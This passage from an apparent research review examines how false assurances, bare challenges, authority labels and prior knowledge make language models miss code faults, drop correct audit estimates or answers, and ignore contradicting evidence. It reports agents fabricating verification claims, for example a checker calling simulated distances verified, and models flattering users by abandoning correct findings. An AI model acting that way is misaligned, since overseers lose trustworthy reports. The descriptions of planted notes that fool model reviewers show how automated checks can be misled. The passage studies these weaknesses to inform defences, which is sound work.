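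But these models could barely tell faulty functions from repaired ones under any kind of context. Half the functions in the set were faulty, and only 49% to 55% of the functions that a model flagged were faulty. Even at 55%, a model that caught 80% of the faulty functions would also flag about 65% of the repaired ones, a d′ of less than 0.5. Such a model will flag both groups at similar rates whatever context it is given, so the close match between the two rates is weak evidence that assurances leave discrimination intact in models that discriminate better.

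Some of the change in willingness could also be reasonable. If an automated analysis is usually right, code it marks safe is less likely to be faulty, so a careful reader should become less suspicious of all such code, including the faulty functions. The label was uninformative in this experiment because the researchers attached it to every function, but the models could not have known that. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that such context may carry real information, but they argue that a reviewer who used an alarming label only as a reason to look more closely would not raise more false alarms, and these models did.

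That reply is stronger against alarming labels than against reassuring ones. It also doesn't rule out that a model gives the label some weight as evidence, alongside what it finds in the code. Detection fell by 25 points on average when the prompt added that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays. This is a clearer sign of a problem, because the added sentence gives no information about whether the code is safe.

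Liu and Gao's result differs partly because their notes made specific claims that the model could verify. A model told that line 12 contains a check can look at line 12, but a "SAFE" label applies to the whole function and gives the model nothing specific to look for. The two findings are compatible if a general label changes how suspicious a model is overall, while a specific assurance stops it from examining one place.

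### Reviewers that doubt too much

Without reassurance in the context, many models clear too few correct cases. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on matched pairs of correct and faulty modules written in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. According to a summary in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), all but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, so some of them had high detection rates in large part because they tended to reject code whether or not it was faulty.

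A reassuring note could help a reviewer that rejects half of all correct code, provided the note is usually true and the reviewer checks it. A company that removed all such notes to protect its reviewer from false ones would lose that benefit.

A model can also flag a faulty case for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 called 74% of the faulty chip modules faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged nine faulty functions that it had otherwise cleared when the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, but it fully identified the real fault in only two.

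Most of the experiments above count verdicts without checking the reasons, so some of the detections lost under false assurances may have been lucky guesses. If an assurance made Llama 3.3 drop only the flags it couldn't correctly explain, its detection rate would fall from 74% to 41%, even though it would still flag every fault it had correctly identified.

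## Do models keep a correct finding after they have stated it?

When a false assurance led a model to miss a problem in the code audits, the model had usually detected that problem only in a different run. A single run or conversation can provide more direct evidence, because it can show the model stating a correct finding and then giving it up. Models do this, but often when nobody has offered them a justification.

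### An audit estimate under challenge

Wang gave nine models the role of assistant to a fictional senior auditor, who had delegated part of the work on a manufacturer's accounts. One of the six cases concerns the allowance for doubtful accounts, the amount a company sets aside to cover customers who may not pay. The manufacturer recorded $850,000, but the audit team applied the previous year's rate to the current figures and expected $1.95 million.

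Management attributed the $1.1 million gap to payment plans signed by two customers, each accounting for $550,000. The documents supported only the first plan, so an auditor following the standards would credit that plan alone and arrive at $1.4 million. The file contained no instruction on how to treat an undocumented explanation.

Each model worked through all six cases eight times, which produced 432 first estimates:

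| First estimate | Value in the allowance case | Items the model credited | Estimates, all six cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's figure | $850,000 | Both | 36 |
| Supported figure | $1.4 million | Only the documented one | 371 |
| Audit team's expectation | $1.95 million | Neither | 23 |
| Elsewhere | – | – | 2 |

Only these first estimates test a justification. The models accepted the undocumented item in 36 trials (8%), and 34 of those acceptances came from Granite 4.2, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Granite divided its 48 estimates equally among the three figures, so it apparently made little use of the documents. The files also listed the evidence item by item, which made the missing document easier to notice than it may be in a real ledger.

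Even the 36 estimates that matched management's figure do not clearly show models overriding a suspicion, because the models had not stated one beforehand and Wang did not run the cases without management's explanation.

Wang then continued the 371 runs that had started at the supported figure. In separate continuations, the engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge), a colleague or the client's finance chief called the estimate too high or too low without giving a reason. This stage tests the effect of pressure more than justification, and a model that gives way has retracted its finding. Wang counted only changes of more than $110,000 in the direction requested.

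When the finance chief asked for a lower estimate, which would have raised the client's reported profit, the models complied in 2 of 371 trials. But Gemma lowered its estimate for the engagement partner in all 38 trials, and Qwen3.8, another open-weight model, did so in 43 of 48. Neither model ever changed its estimate after the neutral control message, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the retractions.

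Qwen also raised its estimate in 44 of 48 trials when the partner called the same figure too low. A comment from the partner, who supervises the work and may have noticed a mistake, is a legitimate reason to look again. But the documents had not changed, so the final estimate depended mostly on the partner's opinion.

The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their estimates in 10 of 538 trials when the partner or colleague asked. They were easier to push upward, raising their estimates in 25% of trials for the partner and 19% for the colleague, compared with 4% after the neutral message. The rate for the partner ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. When they raised an estimate, the models gave less credit to an explanation that the documents supported. An experiment that measured only movement toward management's figure would have missed this excessive doubt.

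Gemma also raised its estimate in 35 of 38 trials when the finance chief called the allowance too low. Wang counts this as yielding, but it is easier to defend than the other retractions because the finance chief was arguing against the client's apparent interest, much like a clerk who admits to paying an invoice twice. Still, the remark contained no fact that could justify a particular figure.

In some messages, the partner said the auditor would have a good chance in a coming round of promotions, or the finance chief said the same about a job opening. The models then yielded in 52 of 1,484 trials, compared with 194 when the same people added an irrelevant sentence. After the finance chief's hint, they referred the matter to a more senior auditor in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 after the irrelevant sentence. The models were more cautious when the challenger seemed to be offering something,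 like the human auditors who planned more tests when management had a visible motive.

Qwen deferred to the partner in 91% of trials without an irrelevant sentence, but in 42% when the partner added one about the time and place of the next team meeting. The exact rates are therefore sensitive to irrelevant details, at least for this model, although the difference between the partner and the finance chief is large.

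### Challenges that give no reason

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put similar pressure on nine models that reason before answering. They used 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in random order in the same conversation. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim that most people disagreed, an insult, and a suggestion that a particular wrong option was correct, but none contained an argument.

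The last column below gives the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned at least once, calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Correct after a challenge, on average | Abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS | 99% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 98% | 7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 97% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 96% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 | 95% | 20% |
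| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 86% | 52% |

The averages make the models look steadier than they were, because a model often returned to the correct answer after a later challenge. Claude 4.5 was right after 86% of challenges but gave up a correct answer at least once on about half of the questions. A user who stopped asking at that point would have had the wrong answer.

No justification from the user caused these retractions, but sometimes the model supplied one itself. Grok-4.1 correctly answered that the skin is the body's largest organ, and the user replied only that the answer should be the liver. The model switched to the liver, credited the user with "an interesting point", and explained that the liver is the largest internal organ. A reader who saw only this explanation might think that a plausible argument had changed the model's answer, but the model produced the argument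 after the user challenged it.

Naming a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective message for every model, and claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. Naming an answer may work partly because it gives the model something definite to defend, whereas "Are you sure?" leaves the model to find an alternative.

Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a high score could reflect either good judgment or a general reluctance to change. The same is true of Claude Opus 5's resistance in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. The nine models Li and colleagues tested are also older than Wang's. Wang's commercial models mostly kept their estimates when the client pushed for a lower one, but they had documents to rely on and faced only one challenge per conversation. Comparing Li's results with Wang's therefore can't show how much newer models have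 improved.

Models also retract what they have read in images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 462 questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. The user then asserted a wrong answer, either along with the question or after the model had answered. The table gives the share of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five ways of asserting it.

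| Model | Asserted with the question | Asserted after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |

Only the second column contains retractions. If stating a finding made a model more likely to keep it, the second column would have lower figures. It does for Grok 4.2 and, by a small margin, for Mistral Small 4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash dropped the finding more often after stating it. The comparison is imperfect because the later message also asked the model to reconsider.

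The users offered no evidence about the image in either version, so a justification did not cause the models to change their answers. The plainest assertion was the most effective. When users made it after the models had answered, the models adopted the wrong answer in 52% of cases, averaged across models, compared with 41% for appeals to other people's agreement and 35% for claims of authority.

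The pathology slides produced the worst results. When the user objected after the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned the correct reading in its written reasoning in 96% of cases. However, many of these correct readings may have been guesses. The questions had yes-or-no answers, and without pressure the five models got between 79 and 99 of the 150 right, not far above the 75 expected from random guessing.

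Claude answered 94 correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest with even odds, it knew about 38 and guessed another 56 correctly. A model that abandons a guess has not given up a well-supported finding, and it is reasonable to change a guess when the user seems to know the answer.

An intervention by Islam and colleagues fits this interpretation. They took cases where a model had adopted the wrong answer under all five wordings and replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the user's false claim in place and let the model answer again. This corrected 79% of the wrong answers on the mathematical questions but only 31% on the pathology slides. The original reasoning on a mathematical problem contains steps that lead to the answer, but the reasoning behind a guess about a slide may contain little to support it.

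Islam and colleagues conclude that a model's answer follows the reasoning. Their evidence is persuasive on the mathematical questions, although a model may also copy a conclusion already in the restored reasoning. They tested only three models, on cases where the user asserted the answer with the question, so the results don't directly explain retractions.

### Adding an argument to the challenge

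Testing whether a justification sways a model more than a bare contradiction requires giving it the same wrong claim with and without an argument. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3.5 27B, using multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in seven preliminary tests. Without any note, the model got about 1% wrong. A note after the answer options that merely named a wrong option raised the error rate to 22%, and adding a persuasive but false argument for that option raised it to 40%.

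The false argument nearly doubled the errors. This is evidence that a justification can override a correct answer, although the loss appears between separate runs and the bare assertion alone caused many errors.

In a second experiment, Ni tested whether the model held on better to an answer that was already in its context. The model first answered questions on its own. Ni then showed the model its recorded reasoning and answer, followed by the wrong claim. When the first answer was correct, including it removed most of the harm from the bare claim but only about half of the harm from the claim with a false argument. In some of the remaining errors, the model retracted its correct answer partly because of the argument.

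The protection also worked when Ni presented the same text as another participant's solution, so the worked reasoning seems to matter more than who it is attributed to. But when the recorded answer was wrong, a bare note naming the right answer corrected 80% of cases without the earlier reasoning and only 23% with it. Earlier reasoning can therefore make a model less likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

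Ni tested one model with extended reasoning switched off, so these rates may not apply to the models in Wang's experiment. Results from Islam and colleagues also suggest the protection isn't universal, since two of their models gave way more often once they had stated an answer.

### Findings that don't change the answer

A model can also notice a problem and set it aside when no one has disputed the problem. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited biological datasets so that they no longer supported the answer to a question. One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human tendon. The answer is PECAM1, which Zhang and Li deleted from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list, then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left".

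They made similar edits for 18 questions and ran three Claude models on each question three times. In 35% of the runs with the evidence withdrawn, the model stated that the data could not decide the question. In 84% of those runs, or about 47 of the 162 total, it still gave the original answer.

This "noticing without acting", as Zhang and Li call it, resembles an ignored finding, but the models did not entirely hide what they had found. The answer file they submitted also included their judgment of whether the data supported their answer, so the doubt was visible to anyone who read past the chosen letter. The 35% may also understate how often the models noticed a problem. In the PECAM1 run, Opus noticed the missing gene but recorded that the data partly supported its answer, so the run doesn't count toward that figure.

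The original answer was also sometimes a reasonable choice. PECAM1 is a marker of endothelial cells, and the data could still show that the other three genes did not fit. If one of the four options had to be right, ruling out the other three was a sound way to find it.

These models set their doubts aside partly because of the answer format and probably also because of competition from prior knowledge, not because of any justification in the context. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the models chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never when the evidence was intact. The benchmark's average score for the original answers on the withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. A reviewer of supplier payments who must choose between "approve" and "reject" could face the same difficulty, since neither option lets them ask for the amendment.

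Zhang and Li also altered the data to support a different option. The models followed the altered data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict.

In one exception, the data showed that RHO, a gene known to be active in the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed this, decided that the RHO data looked mislabeled, and answered "rods" from general knowledge. Sonnet invented this justification itself, and it helped the model set aside what it had read in the data. The explanation was close to the truth, because Zhang and Li had moved the gene's measurements from rods to cones. Sonnet was wrong if its task was to report what the supplied data showed, but a biologist who found the same result would have good reason to suspect an error.

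### Contradicting evidence in long runs

An agent working on a long task can find evidence of an early mistake and still finish without correcting it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure. The agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41.

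In the 19 runs, agents ignored findings. In one, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The 41 runs are harder to classify because nothing in them shows that an agent recognized the contradiction.

These figures don't measure how often agents use contradicting evidence overall, because the sample includes only failed runs. If an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected its mistake, the run probably succeeded and was left out. For example, if agents had used such evidence in 100 successful runs, they would have acted on it in 107 of 168 cases, or 64%, instead of 7 of 68. A Claude model did the classification, and no human checked its judgments about evidence.

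In some of the runs, a false assurance may have overridden a correct finding. In 25 of the 95, the original mistake was a fabrication, such as an agent claiming to have looked something up or verified it when it had not. Other agents could then rely on that claim, as a model might rely on the clerk's word. Wang and colleagues describe checking agents that approved fabricated facts, which is consistent with accepting an assurance without checking it. But the researchers did not rerun the tasks without the fabrications, so they can't say how many of these failures the fabrications caused.

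In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem they had noticed, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Similarly, a reviewer might respond to the foundry's double payment by checking the invoice date while still assuming that the amendment exists.

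In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks and analyzed a sample of the written records that was not limited to failures. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and only 26% showed it revising a belief because evidence had refuted it.

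These rates may overstate the problem. A long record counts toward the 68% even if the agent left only one result unused, and some results need no response. An agent whose first hypothesis is right also has no reason to revise it. Ignored evidence was most common (82%) in procedural tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, and least common (60%) in tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown substance.

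Ríos-García and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their figures show that these agents often used evidence poorly, but not that they reached correct findings and then dropped them. The design did not include a justification.

Agents may also fail to use evidence because they don't understand what it implies. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated organisms, each a network of 20 genes with one hidden fault. Agents could change gene activity and observe the effects before naming the fault. When the available experiments could distinguish between rival explanations, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the correct fault in only 30% of those sessions.

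In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result contradicted the suspicion and fitted the true fault, but after 14 more experiments the agent blamed G008 anyway. Tests by Gogleva and colleagues suggest that the agent failed to work out what the results implied, rather than reaching the correct finding and then abandoning it. They gave seven models the records of real sessions. When the records also listed what each rival fault predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose correctly in 51% to 74%.

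The models could therefore revise their conclusions when they recognized a decisive result, but they often couldn't tell which results were decisive. Gogleva and colleagues offered no false justification, and many of the failures don't fit any of the patterns in the supplier case because the agent had no correct finding to abandon. The same thing could happen with the foundry's ledger, where a reader can use the next quarter's payments to expose the clerk's note only after working out what the note predicts.

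## What gives a justification its force over a model?

A false justification could sway a model because it makes checking seem unnecessary, because it is well argued, or because its source seems reliable. It may also fit the model's prior knowledge, the model may have no better explanation, or training may have rewarded agreement. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they call for different remedies. Experiments have shown that added argument and source labels change models' answers, and there is strong evidence that prior knowledge does too. The evidence for the other three causes is mostly indirect.

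### Assurances and the search for a check

If an assurance ends the search for a safety check, as Liu and Gao suggest, models should dispute false alarms more often than false assurances. To test this, they counted the answers that called a note wrong, using a rule that searched for typical wording:

| Configuration | Disputed false assurances | Disputed false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 28% | 80% |
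| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 7% | 26% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 39% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58% | 53% |
| qwen-plus | 45% | 36% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the rule missed roughly a quarter of the disputes in a sample of answers. The gap also appeared when two language models labeled the sample, with an estimated 43% to 50% of answers rejecting a false assurance and 70% to 81% rejecting a false alarm.

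Kimi K2.6 and qwen-plus are exceptions, since they disputed assurances at least as often as alarms. When qwen-plus disputed a false assurance, it reached the correct verdict in 35 of 37 cases. This may explain why false assurances did not lower qwen-plus's detection rate in the first sample, although they lowered it in a later one.

Models might dispute fewer assurances than alarms simply because assurances are harder to refute. A reader can refute an alarm by finding one check in the code, but can refute an assurance only by establishing that no check exists. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes again in a separate step and asked it only to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

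Deepseek-chat also refuted 2% of the true assurances and 45% of the true alarms. That gives a d′ of about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms, so the model was much better at judging assurances, even though it disputed them less often during audits. Difficulty may still play some part. Among 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the faulty ones.

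Failure to look at the cited code may not fully explain why models accept false assurances. When Liu and Gao printed each note's cited line of code beside the note, detection under false assurances did not improve, even though the line contradicted the note. The model no longer had to find the line, but it still had to compare it with the claim.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) provides related evidence from a Qwen model that made claims it had not established, despite having tools available. The experimenters took 33 of these cases and continued each from the same point with different replies. The model withdrew its claim in all 33 cases when the reply contained disqualifying evidence, and in none when the reply had the same format and length but no information. The model could use the evidence once it had it, so the problem was its failure to obtain it. However, the experimenters had selected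 cases with unsupported claims, and the test did not involve a false assurance.

Most of the models in Liu and Gao's study dispute assurances less often than alarms, and at least one of them can refute most false assurances when asked. These results do not establish that the missing check causes the wrong verdicts. Liu and Gao acknowledge that training to agree with users, or a prompt about security that makes alarms stand out, could produce the same pattern.

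### Arguments, length and irrelevant details

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether an argument adds anything to a bare claim. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. Roughly half of the original answers were correct, and when one was wrong, the challenge always gave the right answer. Formal challenges asked the model to assess the other model's answer, shown with all, some or none of its reasoning, while casual challenges were a single remark.

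| Challenge | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal, with half the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% |
| Formal, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Among the formal challenges, adding the full reasoning nearly tripled the share of correct answers that models abandoned, with an increase in all eight models. A reasoned justification is therefore more persuasive than a bare claim when the form of the message stays the same. Ni's experiment with false arguments had the same result in a newer model.

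The added reasoning also doubled the share of wrong answers that models corrected. If a switch away from a wrong answer counts as a hit and a switch away from a correct one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.5 with or without the reasoning. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the reasoning mainly made models more willing to switch and did little to help them tell good challenges from bad ones.

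The most effective challenge, "The answer should be C," contained no argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive style. But the formal challenges also told the model to take its own earlier analysis into account, which may have helped it keep some correct answers. A model could also read "should be" as an instruction about what to write.

The quality of an argument matters somewhat. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. The challenger's reasoning scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the models' own when they switched answers, and 2.6 points lower when they did not. Switching in response to better reasoning seems sensible, though the same fluent writing that persuaded the models could also have raised Gemini's scores.

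An argument can mislead without strong language. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models that judge answers about images read explanations written with 41 techniques. Three models, including the one that wrote the explanations and one of the judges, rated how much each technique relied on devices such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority. The three models' ratings agreed closely but did not predict how far the explanations misled the judges. A filter that removed only pushy language would therefore have missed many of the harmful explanations, and it would also miss the clerk's note about the amendment.

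Length can sway a model even when it adds no content. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five models compare two answers, one padded with fluent but redundant text. With an ordinary prompt, the padding shifted between 4% and 11% of outcomes toward the longer answer. It affected the models' explanations more, and 30% to 55% of them used language that favored the padded answer. The effect on verdicts is small compared with that of the full arguments in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, so length alone probably can't explain why those arguments persuaded models.

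When the evidence is already in the context, a sound argument may add very little. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one model checks another's proposed answer with access to the supporting documents. Removing the proposing model's accurate reasoning changed the share of correct final answers by at most one percentage point, and rewording the reasoning also made little difference. Factual errors in the reasoning had a larger, harmful effect.

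A model's own argument also protects it only modestly against pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) challenged nine models on a moral judgment after placing either the judgment alone or the judgment with the model's own reasoning in the context. Including the reasoning reduced the effect of the challenge by only about three percentage points on average. Ni found stronger protection on questions with a correct answer, where worked reasoning contains steps that a model can check. A moral judgment offers less to check, which may explain the difference.

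Even text that doesn't argue for anything can mislead a model's reasoning. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an unnecessary passage that looked relevant. The passage was typically 37 words long, in a problem of about 226 words. Adding it reduced accuracy from 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

Models that reason before answering lost 11 percentage points of accuracy, and models without such a mode lost 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the loss. When the models did explain their answers, the passage lowered the share of answers with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the share that followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed (86% and 85%). A reader who checked only whether the explanations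 were coherent would therefore have missed most of the passage's effect.

Akimitsu also reports that accuracy fell most on problems the models rated as easy, dropping by 18 points in the quarter rated easiest and by 6 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models never solved many of the hard problems even without the passage, so accuracy on hard problems had less room to fall. When Akimitsu excluded the problems that a model seldom solved, the trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

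The experiment did not compare the added passage with an obviously irrelevant one of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the extra text rather than its apparent relevance. The added passage also did not excuse an anomaly, so the result is better evidence that models struggle to ignore plausible material than that they accept false explanations.

### The source of the claim

Studies of whether models defer to authority appear to disagree sharply. Kumar added a note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. Kumar also gave five of the models notes that named the same wrong answer in weaker wording. All five followed a hedged suggestion least often and a verified source most often.

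Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's stated expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with the user's wrong opinion. They added the opinion to multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

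The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Wang, Li and colleagues changed the credentials of the person talking to the model. Kumar's note implied that somebody had already verified the information, which makes it a false assurance as well as an appeal to authority. A professor can be wrong about a particular answer, but anyone who had really verified a source should have caught the error.

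Kumar also compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert, and the source was more persuasive in most of the models. The wording also differed, because the user was only "pretty sure". When Kumar changed only the speaker, the source still had an advantage of 20 to 50 points in the three models tested. Ni warns that many such comparisons also move the claim to a different place in the prompt, but Kumar found the same pattern whether the claim came before the question or after the answer options.

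The effect of claimed expertise probably also depends on the model. Wang, Li and colleagues used small, older models, and the internal activity of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was very similar for users at all three levels of expertise, so it had little basis for deferring more to a professor than to a novice. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), a later study of 11 models, found that wrong endorsements misled models more as the endorser's expertise rose. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

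Other recent models resist authority. Neither of Kumar's notes made Gemini 3.1 Pro follow the wrong answer more often. Wang cites a benchmark of 22 models in which the advanced ones followed an authoritatively worded false claim on at most 11% of questions, while an older model followed it on 80%. The advanced models' rates are far below most of Kumar's figures, even though Kumar also tested recent models such as GPT-5.4. The benchmark and Kumar's experiment used different questions and wording, so neither set of figures shows how models in general respond to authority.

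An appeal to authority can make a model more accurate even when it supports a wrong answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attached authoritative statements to wrong answers, and accuracy on one set of questions about human preferences rose by 8%. The paper suggests that the statements sometimes led models to check the claim again. Models were more likely to defer to the statements on factual questions. In one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly and then deferred to a false citation.

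Following a verified source is often sensible, because such sources are usually right. But Kumar's models could not inspect the source or find out who had verified it. A clerk could write "verified by accounts payable" in a supplier's file as easily as "checked, fine", so a model should give the label weight only if someone other than the clerk controls it.

### Training and the path to the wrong answer

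Training on human preferences rewards agreement, which could explain why models give way to users. Consistent with this, Kim and Khashabi found that models rejected their own correct answer less often when the opposing argument didn't come from a user. When a user made the argument in conversation, the models rejected their answer in 45% of cases on average. The average fell to 31% when the models saw the same two answers side by side, with neither presented as a user's objection, and were asked which was more accurate. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

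But training on preferences can't be the only cause. The seven models that Wang, Li and colleagues tested included OPT and Pythia, base models with no training to please users. Every model agreed with the user's wrong opinion at least 47% of the time. Base models may do this because the user's opinion is a strong clue about which letter comes next, particularly on questions they can't answer. To measure the effect of preference training, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model trained with and without it.

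Studies of models' internal activity can help locate where the correct answer loses out. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. Wang, Li and colleagues calculated which answer Llama 3.1 8B would favor if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. Without the user's opinion, the model came to favor the correct answer in the later layers. With the opinion, it never strongly favored the correct answer, and by about layer 19 it leaned toward the user's. On average, then, the user's opinion prevented the correct answer from taking the lead, rather than causing the model to abandon it later.

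They also swapped internal activity between runs. Inserting activity from a run without the opinion made the model agree with the user less often, and the reverse swap made it agree more. This shows that the activity affects the answer. But they swapped it at layer 32, the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its answer, so the result reveals little about where the opinion first took effect.

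Kumar intervened earlier, at layer 5 in Qwen3.5, layer 16 in GPT-OSS and layer 22 in OLMo 3.1. The method compares a model's activity with and without a cue, such as the verified source, to find a pattern associated with it. Kumar then removed that pattern while the model read the misleading note. The table shows how much this changed the share of wrong answers that each model followed, in percentage points:

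| Model | Pattern removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a pattern mainly affected deference to the matching cue, but in OLMo 3.1, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user pattern did. Still, in all three models, suppressing deference to the user left most deference to the source intact.

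The large reductions also suggest that the correct answer was still available. Kumar scored these tests by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct and wrong answers, so removing the source pattern usually made the correct answer the more probable one again. In a separate test, Kumar added a pattern associated with endorsement to prompts that contained no endorsement. This alone made OLMo 3.1 switch to the wrong answer on 59% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Qwen3.5 on 16%.

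This is good evidence that specific internal activity causes some of the deference, but only in some models. The same kind of intervention had no reliable effect on Gemma 4, even though the misleading notes swayed it. Models also differed in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where Gemma 3 12B represented agreement on facts and agreement on opinions in a more unified way than Llama 3.1 8B did. There may be no single mechanism that developers could correct in every model.

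Kumar did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source after the intervention. If they couldn't, the intervention would have made them less likely to accept any source, rather than better at judging them. All of these internal studies used a wrong answer that somebody asserted, not an innocent explanation for an anomaly, so a justification might take effect at a different point.

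### What the model already knows

A model's prior knowledge can compete with evidence in the context, and a justification that fits that knowledge may have an advantage. Zhang and Li tested this competition directly in the biology experiment where they altered datasets to support a different answer. For ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless label in both the data and the question. The measurements stayed the same, but a model could no longer recall what each gene usually does.

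Without the data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With the original data, accuracy hardly changed, so the models could still do the analysis. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 58% of runs with the real names and 93% with the labels. The GPT models' results changed in the same way.

Much of the earlier failure therefore came from what the models associated with the names, not from an inability to read the data. Zhang and Li caution that replacing the names also removed other clues to meaning, so they treat prior knowledge as an important explanation but not necessarily the only one. A comparison between models also suggests that prior knowledge matters. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the most questions correctly without data and followed the altered data least often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the fewest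 correctly and followed the altered data most often. With only three Claude models, though, this could be a coincidence.

A careful scientist's distrust of data that contradicts well-established biology does not seem to be the main reason the models didn't follow the altered data. If it were, they should have followed alterations that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, much more often. They followed those in 67% of runs, compared with 61% overall. Hiding the names had a far larger effect.

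Removing prior knowledge helped less when the data could not answer the question. After Zhang and Li deleted the relevant evidence, the models earned 79% of the available credit for the original answers with the real names and still earned 52% without them. The models could still reach those answers by ruling out the other options.

In the foundry's case, the relevant prior knowledge is general and comes from training on many ordinary business documents in which suppliers change payment dates for innocent reasons. The clerk's note fits that pattern. A reviewer should take the pattern into account, since most supplier accounts are sound, but it is a mistake to let it outweigh specific evidence, such as a contracts folder with no amendment in it. The gene experiment makes it more plausible that models make this mistake, but it did not include a justification, so it can't show how much prior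 knowledge adds to a false note's effect.

### Suspicion without a rival explanation

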